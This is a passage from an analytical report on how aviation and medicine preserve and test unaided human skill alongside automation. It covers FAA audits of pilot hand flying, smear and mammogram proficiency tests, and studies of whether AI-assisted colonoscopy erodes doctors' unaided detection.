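The Inspector General's auditors examined how well the FAA was protecting these skills. They visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and spoke to managers, pilots and FAA inspectors. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA was therefore encouraging pilots to fly by hand more often but had no way of knowing how often they did.

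Airline training gave little explicit attention to monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. Only 5 of the 19 initial simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed mentioned it. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the calls that pilots make aloud. Eight of the nine airlines covered monitoring in their courses on teamwork and decision-making, but according to an industry report cited in the audit, such courses give little guidance on how to manage attention when several tasks compete for it.

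None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of them restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in those.

The FAA's tests had a similar gap. They required pilots to show proficiency in take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but let them use varying levels of automation. One pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake that would count against them. When candidates can use automation in a test, the examiner may learn only how well they use it.

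Pilots were also poor judges of their own ability. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced American airline pilots. Of these pilots, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The researchers tested them using only the basic instruments that would remain after an automation failure. The pilots needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard. Their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land.

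The auditors asked the FAA to develop metrics for monitoring, and standards for deciding whether pilots had enough opportunity to practise hand flying. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but would not base training on metrics. On hand flying, it pointed to a rule it published in 2013, which requires simulator training in slow flight, stall recovery, manually flown arrivals and departures, and the loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Air France accident. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

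### What the FAA now recommends

The FAA collected its advice in an advisory circular, AC 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which it lists as active. The circular does not have the force of law. Regulations require airlines to train pilots in the subjects it covers, but an airline may meet those requirements in another way.

Its starting point is that each pilot should be fully able to fly the aircraft by hand, whatever automation is fitted. Airlines should therefore permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. At least periodically, this should include the entire departure and arrival, and it could extend to the whole flight. The captain should decide when hand flying is appropriate, considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. Pilots should also practise with different combinations of systems on and off. Bainbridge similarly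 proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift.

The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This advice is sensible, but it leaves airlines without a minimum to meet, and a captain who is short of time can always justify leaving the autopilot on.

On testing, the FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their underlying skill. It suggests unexpected tasks instead, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. The examiner should also let the exercise run to its natural end, because stopping after the first emergency steps does not show whether the pilot could have landed. If the controls that keep the aircraft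 balanced start moving on their own, for example, the pilot should have to diagnose the problem, work through the checklists and land.

Other professions could follow this recommendation. To test unaided skill, a law firm could give a lawyer a client's papers and ask for finished advice rather than corrections to a nearly complete draft.

The circular assigns one pilot to fly and the other to monitor, although both must watch the flight path. It advises pilots to stay involved by mentally flying the aircraft while the autopilot or the other pilot is in control. A monitoring pilot who sees a deviation should point it out, then suggest a correction, then take the controls if necessary. Airlines should also remove procedures that distract pilots at critical moments. One airline dropped a compulsory passenger announcement at 10,000 feet because it occupied one pilot when air traffic control was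 likely to give new instructions.

The guidance on managing automation covers how the systems work, when not to use them, and what to do when they behave unexpectedly. People who enter data into these systems often overlook their own mistakes. The FAA cites an industry report in which pilots failed to notice 44% of a sample of input and usage errors. It recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots use rules of thumb to judge whether a figure is plausible before relying on it. They can compare a doubtful figure with other sources if they have time, or make a simpler, more conservative choice if they don't.

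A surveyor could do much the same by estimating a price range from recent sales before opening the valuation software. This check would catch an extra zero, but not a valuation that was 5% too high. The surveyor also needs enough experience to recognise a plausible price.

### Whether the measures work

No study or audit described here shows that these measures have preserved pilots' skills or prevented accidents. Three years after the FAA's first alert, the Inspector General found that the agency had not determined whether airlines had given pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

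The question has also come before the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. A working paper submitted to its assembly proposed that ICAO develop recommendations for maintaining manual skills and that states act to reduce dependence on automation (ICAO, 2019). It also proposed a panel on training and licensing to take up the work. *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*, a paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers, reports that automation dependency was still one of 13 items on that panel's active programme in April 2026 (Straume, 2026). It reports no findings or proposed rules on automation dependency.

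The same paper discusses a related reform, competency-based training, which judges people by what they can do instead of by the hours they have logged. ICAO prefers this method, but the panel concedes in its statement of the problem that, in many areas, there is too little evidence that it works to justify changing the core licensing requirements.

The European Union's aviation safety agency updated its bulletin on manual flying in June 2025. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a summary by the training organisation Swan Fly, describes the bulletin as non-mandatory. The bulletin encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, where the risks allow, on ordinary flights, and to use flight data to monitor the effects.

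The most recent survey of airline practice covered just over 20 airlines. Sunjoo Advani presented it at a training conference in 2025, in work developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the airlines admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. All the European airlines claimed to have this knowledge and to train hand flying in simulators and on ordinary flights. These are training managers' accounts of their own airlines, so they may be too favourable.

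In separate data from one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots made large rudder movements during the approach after they disconnected the autopilot. Advani also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. Neither finding shows a decline over time, and the second is an anecdote, but they suggest that some experienced pilots fly poorly by hand despite a decade of official encouragement to practise.

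Accident figures are unlikely to settle whether practising manual flying helps, because crashes are rare. Suppose poor manual flying causes an average of two accidents a year in a region, and better practice halves that number. Over five years, there would be five accidents on average instead of ten. But even if practice had no effect, chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time. Aircraft, training and air traffic control would also have changed, so a regulator could not be sure what had caused the improvement.

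A better evaluation would measure skill directly. An airline could randomly assign some pilots to fly a set number of arrivals by hand each month, leave the rest to their usual habits, and test both groups in the simulator a year later with unexpected failures. If the trial compared several amounts of practice, it could also supply the evidence the FAA wants before anyone sets a quota.

### How far the precedent carries

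The airline precedent is limited even within aviation, because nearly all of Casner's pilots had learned to fly thoroughly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. In 2014 Airbus announced that pilots learning its new A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before the automation was introduced. A trainee lawyer who has drafted with a chatbot from the first week has no earlier skill to maintain through occasional practice.

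The finding about thinking skills is a warning for other professions, since law, surveying and diagnosis consist almost entirely of thinking. If those skills fade as navigation did, practising once a year would not be enough. The comparison is loose, however, because navigating by beacon means following a fixed procedure while the aircraft keeps moving. A lawyer who reads AI drafts all day also still uses legal knowledge, whereas Casner's pilots were not using beacons.

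Aviation can test people well because a simulator instructor chooses the failure, knows the right response and can measure a 300-foot deviation exactly. A law examiner could plant an overruled case in a draft, but lawyers may disagree about whether the draft also omits the best argument. An examiner could test surveyors on houses that have since sold, although a sale price is an imperfect measure of value. Advani described simulators as "very forgiving" and unable to reproduce fatigue, real weather or the surprise of an unexpected event. Where known answers exist, desk-based professions can use more realistic tests, such as giving a lawyer a real file with the names changed.

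Pilots can practise on passenger flights partly because a second pilot is watching, though this is not a complete safeguard. Both pilots of a UPS cargo flight failed to monitor their altitude before the plane crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013. A sole practitioner has no second person watching, but she usually has more time. If she does a job unaided before running the software, she can get immediate feedback by comparing her work with its output. That feedback is only as reliable as the software, which may make the same mistake she did.

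Repeated testing is harder to introduce in other professions. Airline pilots know when they enter the profession that they will face simulator checks for as long as they fly. Lawyers and surveyors qualified expecting no further examinations, and many would resist one that could end their careers. A professional body could begin with tests that guide further training and do not affect the licence. It would still have to ensure that candidates worked without AI, or they would rely on it as pilots rely on the autopilot.

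Aviation also learns from its failures because they are hard to miss. A crash leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a public investigation, whereas a badly drafted lease may cause no trouble for ten years. Software could record what a machine proposed and what the practitioner changed, much as airlines collect data from routine flights. But respondents to Advani's survey said that pilots avoided hand flying because they feared the monitoring system would flag their deviations. If a firm used its records to penalise mistakes made while practising, people would probably stop practising.

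Aviation differs most from desk-based work in what unaided skill is for. A pilot may have seconds to take over, but most desk-based work can wait until the software is working again, so preparing for a sudden takeover is a weak reason to practise it unaided. The case for practice depends more on whether people who can do the work themselves are better at catching the machine's mistakes.

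## How medicine tests the people who read its images and slides

Medicine has long tested whether a person who looks at hundreds of normal images will notice the rare abnormal one. This is closer to checking AI output than what airlines mainly test, which is whether pilots can cope when the machine stops working. American laboratories test everyone who reads cervical smears, and British breast screening tests everyone who reads mammograms. Both schemes predate today's AI, but they show what it takes to test practitioners individually and how well the results predict their daily work.

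### The annual test for reading cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a laboratory checks under a microscope for early signs of cancer. Specialist laboratory staff called cytotechnologists usually screen the slides, and doctors called pathologists confirm any abnormality. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the American rules to a 1987 newspaper report on "Pap mills", laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush.

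Congress passed a law in 1988 that required periodic testing of individual readers, but the national test began only in 2005. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs the scheme. The agency's *Informational Supplement* (2006) attributes the delay to technical difficulties and a shortage of qualified testing organisations and suitable slides.

The rules appear in eCFR's *Title 42*, the online edition of the federal health regulations. Once a year, everyone who reads smears must examine 10 slides within two hours and score at least 90%. The consequences of failure build up:

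- After one failure, the reader takes another 10-slide test within 45 days.
- After two, the reader needs remedial training, and somebody else must re-examine every smear they read until they pass a 20-slide test.
- After three, the reader must stop reading smears until they have completed at least 35 hours of formal education and passed another 20-slide test.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* requires three pathologists to agree on the diagnosis of each test slide, and a biopsy to confirm any cancer or precancerous change. A correct answer earns 10 points. Missing a cancer does more harm than a false alarm, so the scoring penalises it more heavily. A pathologist who mistakes one normal slide for a high-grade lesion, the most serious category, earns nothing for that slide but can still pass with 90. A pathologist who calls one high-grade lesion normal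 loses five points instead of earning 10, and therefore fails with a score of 85 at most.

This scoring gives an unsure reader a reason to answer "high-grade". Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists*, looked for such defensive answers in 420,079 responses to slides without abnormalities. They compared the compulsory test with an earlier educational programme. Readers called 1.0% of the plainly normal slides high-grade in the educational programme and 1.4% in the test. But across all the negative slides, including those with infections or healing tissue, pathologists' rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, and cytotechnologists' barely changed. The testers had also removed slides on which readers often disagreed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pressure.

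### Who fails, and what a pass predicts

Failing the cytology proficiency test has become rare, except among pathologists who screen slides without a cytotechnologist. The 2005 figures come from *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, and the 2025 figures from CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| Reader | Failed first test, 2005 | Failed first test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
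| Cytotechnologists | 7% | 3% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 10% | 3% |
| Pathologists working without one | 33% | 16% |
| All readers | 9% | 3% |

Pathologists who normally work with a cytotechnologist may take the test on slides that a cytotechnologist has already marked and labeled with a diagnosis. This is much like reading a scan that software has marked. A pass shows that the pair did well, but not whether the pathologist would have found the abnormal cells alone. Pathologists who work without help fail more often, which is consistent with the marks helping others pass, although the two groups may also differ in experience.

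The test has removed very few people. In *Pap proficiency testing*, Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014) report that six physicians and no cytotechnologists failed two or three retests between 2006 and 2013 in the version run by the College of American Pathologists. They conclude that most readers are proficient and that there is no solid evidence that the test improves patient care. They raise these doubts as insiders, since all three had roles at the College, which sells the test. Almost everyone passes, which could also mean that the test is too easy to identify weak readers.

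They suggest that the test has also helped less directly, by discouraging pathologists who screen alone from continuing. Consistent with this, the number of these pathologists taking the test fell by 61% between 2005 and 2025, from 468 to 183, while the total number of readers fell by a third. Other changes in how laboratories organise their work could explain part of the difference.

The best evidence on whether test scores predict real work predates the national test. In *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners*, Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues (1999) re-examined slides from 40,245 women, which 81 screeners had already read, and compared the screeners' accuracy with their test scores. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that a 10-slide test gives "some indication" of true performance.

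Ten slides are too few to judge one person's accuracy well. Keenlyside and colleagues found that 15% of high-grade lesions had been called normal. If a reader who misses that share in daily work takes a test with two high-grade slides of ordinary difficulty, they will still recognise both 72% of the time.

### Checks on everyday smear reading

Besides the test, the regulations require a supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that readers have called negative before the laboratory reports the results, according to the eCFR. The sample must be random and include women at higher risk. When a woman has a new high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any of her negative slides it holds from the previous five years. It then compares each reader's record with the whole laboratory's.

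These checks use ordinary cases and look for the errors that nobody complains about. They also show that a regulator can set a minimum sample size, which RICS did not do for bulk AI output.

However, people who recheck slides can miss things too. Gill (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, cited a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears over three months and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. That is about 3,000 smears per cytotechnologist. If one in 1,000 smears contained a missed abnormality and the rescreeners found them all, only about 5% of the cytotechnologists should have had no errors. Either the laboratory's screening was exceptionally good or its rescreening was poor.

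Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours. Under the regulations, this is an absolute maximum, not a target. A supervisor sets a lower personal limit if the reader's error record justifies one, and reviews it at least every six months.

Semi-automated imaging systems help cytotechnologists screen slides faster. A review in CAP Today, the College's magazine, concludes that the faster reading cancels out the accuracy gained from the imaging, and that the limit of 100 slides a day is too high for most people even with it. An employer that responds to AI by giving each practitioner more output to check could lose the benefit in the same way. A personal workload limit based on measured errors would guard against that.

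### PERFORMS, the British test for mammogram readers

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) has run for more than 30 years. *Guidance for breast screening mammographers* requires everyone who reads mammograms for the National Health Service programme to take part. Test sets are available twice a year, and each has 60 cases, with far more cancers than a normal day's work.

A test set can show a problem with someone's reading in an afternoon, which is useful because cancers are too rare for a quick audit of real cases. *Look how far we have come* puts the rate at about 8 to 15 per 1,000 women screened in rich countries, and reports that such an audit can take years to show whether one reader meets national standards.

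PERFORMS has no fixed pass mark like the American 90%. It flags readers who score significantly lower than their colleagues and offers them personalised training. This is gentler, but if AI software weakened every reader's skill at the same rate, the average would fall and the scheme would flag nobody. It could detect such a decline by reusing some old cases and comparing this year's readers with those of ten years ago.

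Readers' results on the PERFORMS test correlate only weakly with their results in real breast screening. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recall rates, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. They are weak partly because a reader's real record contains so few cancers that it is itself uncertain. The claim in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) that PERFORMS "accurately reflects" real-life reading is therefore generous.

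The test is more useful for finding the weakest readers, since those it flagged also had significantly lower cancer detection rates in practice. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) found that readers who did poorly in practice at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women scored lower on the test. PERFORMS can therefore help a manager decide whose work to examine more closely, but it would be a poor way to rank competent readers.

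Test sets may also help readers improve. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set on features that do not need a recall, to tackle a rise in false alarms. Chen and colleagues compared 317 readers' results in the test rounds before and after it and found significantly fewer recalls afterwards, though the comparison was of test results, not real screening. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers in practice. Those who found more of the cancers in the test improved their real detection rate more (correlation 0.69), but so did those who raised more false alarms in the test. Some may have found more cancers simply by recalling more women.

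PERFORMS can test software too. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, which the AI company Lunit funded, tested an AI system on 600 cases that British readers had already read for PERFORMS between 2012 and 2023. Researchers can use such a comparison to count the errors that people and software share. The obvious next step is to show readers the AI's answers and measure how well the readers check those answers.

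### Minimum reading volumes

Britain and the United States also require mammogram readers to keep in practice. *Breast screening*, British guidance on image reading, sets a minimum of 5,000 reported cases a year for each reader. At least 4,000 must be screening cases, and the reader must be the first of the two readers for at least 1,500. Local services should check the numbers at least every quarter.

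Federal rules in the United States require radiologists to read at least 960 mammography examinations over two years, less than a tenth of the British rate. A radiologist who falls short must read either 240 examinations or enough to reach 960, whichever is fewer, under direct supervision before working alone again.

A minimum-volume rule is easy to enforce because it only requires counting, but it does not measure how accurately anyone reads. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011) found in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* that radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms and detected a similar share of cancers. That supports setting some minimum, although better readers may also attract more work.

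Reading volume also determines how much a reader can learn from real cases. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 4,000 screening cases a year would have about 32 cancers among them. One who reads the American minimum of 480 a year would have about four, too few to notice a decline in their own detection.

AI complicates these rules in two ways. A mammogram read with software counts the same as one read without it, so a radiologist could meet the minimum every year without practising unaided. And if AI cuts the total reading, there may not be enough cases for everybody to meet the minimum. If reading fell by 44%, as it did in the Swedish MASAI trial, a service where 100 people each read 5,000 cases would have enough work for only 56 of them at that rate. It would have to employ fewer readers or give each one less practice.

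### The first software for reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, soon began paying extra for its use. Hospitals adopted it quickly. Radiologists were supposed to read each image themselves, then look at the marks and reconsider.

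Two large studies later compared mammography results with and without CAD. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

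| Result | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the facilities recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 after they introduced CAD, and the biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. The increase in false alarms was too large to be chance. The share of cancers found also rose, but that could easily have been chance.

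Lehman and colleagues tested CAD in later years, after most American screening had adopted it, and still found no improvement on any measure. This weakens the objection that the software may have been too new for radiologists to use well in the earlier study. Among the radiologists in Lehman's study who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who found 87% of cancers alone would find about 78% with the software. The interval also includes very small effects, and neither study assigned CAD at random.

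False marks are one likely reason for the disappointing results. If CAD puts an average of two marks on each mammogram, a radiologist reading 1,000 mammograms sees 2,000 marks and only four or five cancers, and so has to dismiss nearly every mark. An image without marks may also look safer than it is. The rule that radiologists read each image before seeing the marks did not prevent this, though nobody could be sure that they always followed it.

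By 2015 the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on CAD, according to Lehman and colleagues. CAD had been approved and paid for well before anyone knew how it affected accuracy in ordinary use.

The higher cancer detection in MASAI is much stronger evidence than CAD had when hospitals bought it. MASAI was a randomised trial, so differences between clinics or patients are unlikely to explain the result. Its software also differed from CAD. Besides marking images, it sorted them by risk, so that most needed one reader instead of two. Current systems also learn from large collections of mammograms, whereas CAD relied more on features that engineers had chosen. MASAI measured readers and software together, however, so it cannot show how well those readers would work without the software after ten years of using it.

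### What doctors propose for the AI era

Most of the specific proposals for preserving unaided skill come from colonoscopy. Doctors made them in letters responding to the 2025 study that found a fall in unaided detection. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of the Sheba Medical Center in Israel, called for trainees to have structured competence assessments and periodic sessions with the AI switched off. They also wanted teaching on flat growths called serrated polyps, which they argued AI does little to help doctors find.

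In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues proposed "dual-track competence", in which doctors stay vigilant without AI and learn good judgement with it. Hospitals would audit results with and without AI separately, and schedule practice without AI in routine work or simulation. They did not think every loss of practice was harmful. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor may give more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or misleading.

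*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. But the measures with a long record all predate AI, and the letters contain no trial of the new safeguards.

| Measure | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Annual smear test | Compulsory in the US | Weak link with real performance, no solid evidence of better care |
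| PERFORMS | Compulsory in UK breast screening | Weak link overall, better at finding the weakest readers |
| Minimum reading volumes | Required in the UK and US | Higher volume goes with fewer false alarms |
| AI-off sessions | Proposed for colonoscopy | Not evaluated in the letters that propose them |
| Separate audits with and without AI | Proposed for colonoscopy | Not evaluated in the letter that proposes them |
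| Reading before seeing the AI's answer | Standard instruction for CAD, now proposed for AI | No clear gain in accuracy |

Of the newer proposals, having doctors read each case before they see the machine's output has the most evidence, and that evidence is discouraging. CAD did not improve accuracy, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues the order made no significant difference overall. These results cover only accuracy at the time of reading. Reading first may still preserve skill, because the doctor practises on every case, but only a study lasting months or years could show that.

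### Cost, realism and the patient's interest

The people being tested are usually short of time, but these schemes take up fairly little of it. Two PERFORMS sets a year come to 120 cases, or 2.4% of the British minimum workload. Sessions without AI would take more time, since they give up some of what AI saves. If a screening service with MASAI's 44% saving did one session in 20 without AI, its saving would fall to about 42%. Building a good test is the larger burden. American regulators needed years to find enough suitable slides, and a profession without biopsies to confirm the answers would find it harder.

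Critics also object that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Competency assessment and proficiency testing* (2000) warns that the proficiency test for smear readers cannot duplicate normal working conditions and that there is often no certain answer to score against. A reader who expects several cancers in 60 cases will look harder than one who expects one in 100. The weak correlations between test scores and real work support this objection. A test therefore shows roughly what somebody can do when alert, and a reader who fails even then probably needs help. To measure routine performance, a department has to rescreen real cases or slip known ones into the normal workload. Congress asked for unannounced tests under normal working conditions, but CMS told readers that they would usually have advance notice.

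The strongest objection to AI-off sessions is that patients may be worse off. If MASAI's gain in cancer detection held elsewhere, radiologists working without AI would miss one more cancer for about every 700 women screened, and no department should accept that just to give its staff practice.

Radiologists can practise by reading stored mammograms before they see the AI's results. The woman still gets the benefit of the AI before anyone decides whether to recall her. Trainees can also work through old cases whose outcomes are known.

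Colonoscopy skill is harder to test because the doctor has to find the polyp during the procedure. Simulation and recorded video avoid this problem but don't test how the doctor handles the instrument. A hospital that switches AI off for real patients should be able to show that the likely loss is small, but the size of that loss is uncertain. In their reply to the letters, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori, three of the researchers behind the colonoscopy study, noted that several randomised trials found better detection with AI, while many observational studies found no benefit. They added that if doctors in a trial had already lost some unaided skill, they would do worse without AI than they once did, which would make AI's benefit look larger than it is.

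## Does working with AI weaken unaided skill?

Practice and testing without AI are worth the effort only if working with AI makes people worse at doing the work without it. The evidence on experienced practitioners is conflicting and comes mainly from colonoscopy. The evidence on learners is more consistent, but most of it comes from short experiments outside the licensed professions.

### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

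In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial of the software, which came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors who regularly used AI also performed many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those the same doctors performed in the three months before AI arrived. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

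The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one precancerous adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

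### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. A large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before they introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

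Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload might have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra ones partly replaced screening work, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures did. A more serious possibility is that the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas.

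The later group of patients included more men (45% compared with 38%), who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger (median age 59 compared with 62), and younger patients have fewer. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma in the later group (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). However, they adjusted for age only by whether patients were over or under 60, and did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences probably remain.

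The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If the patients were comparable and the software helped even a little, the doctors' own searching must have become much worse. A change in the patients would explain more simply why both later rates were below 28.4%. But this drop was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it is only weak evidence.

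The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women performed about a quarter of the later colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. Some of the women may have had an unusually good three months before AI arrived and then returned to their normal rate. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point about the centres with the highest initial rates, which fell furthest.

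The most important missing information is how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Doctors who hurry are likely to see less, so without these times nobody can tell whether the doctors had become less skilled or were just spending less time looking.

Critics, including Margondai and colleagues, also point out that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it seems. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, but they are so uncommon that the data are also compatible with a fall of nearly half.

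Budzyń and two of his co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to van de Sande and other correspondents. That is fair, because the fall is large enough to take seriously but the study cannot show that AI caused it.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after giving it up. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers, and the other six more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

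The percentages below are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but made no measurable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after it stopped using AI than before it started.

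Some change is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, which narrowly excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate. But a true odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall of about 4 points, is compatible with both studies. For the less experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of nearly 7, so they could have lost a meaningful amount of skill or kept nearly all of what AI had added.

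The apparent improvement in the less experienced doctors' detection rate, from 31.9% to 36.3%, is misleading. The group's average rose because the three of the seven doctors who had started with the lowest rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the final figure would still have been 35.8%.

Their patients in the final phase were also older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which these doctors found polyps less often. Both changes should have made polyps easier to find. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients, so a small decline could have gone undetected.

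These doctors' first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, long enough for someone still learning to improve. If they would have improved without AI, their unchanged performance could mean that AI held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so unchanged performance may also be normal. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have shown which explanation was right.

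### Why the two studies may disagree

The Polish researchers counted patients with an adenoma of any size, while the Norwegians counted patients with any polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across. A doctor who had stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would do worse only on the Polish measure. This explanation is plausible, because many of the extra growths that AI finds are small. It would also be fairly reassuring, because small adenomas are much less likely to become dangerous. However, the Norwegian measure depends on doctors' estimates of size, which differ from one doctor to another.

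Timing may matter more, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided detection may suffer while people use AI regularly and recover after they stop. Few hospitals are likely to abandon their software, so the Polish arrangement is closer to what most would face if the system failed for a day.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been at little risk of losing skill. AI did not measurably improve their detection, and some may have largely ignored it. Those who did would still have done all the searching themselves and so kept practising.

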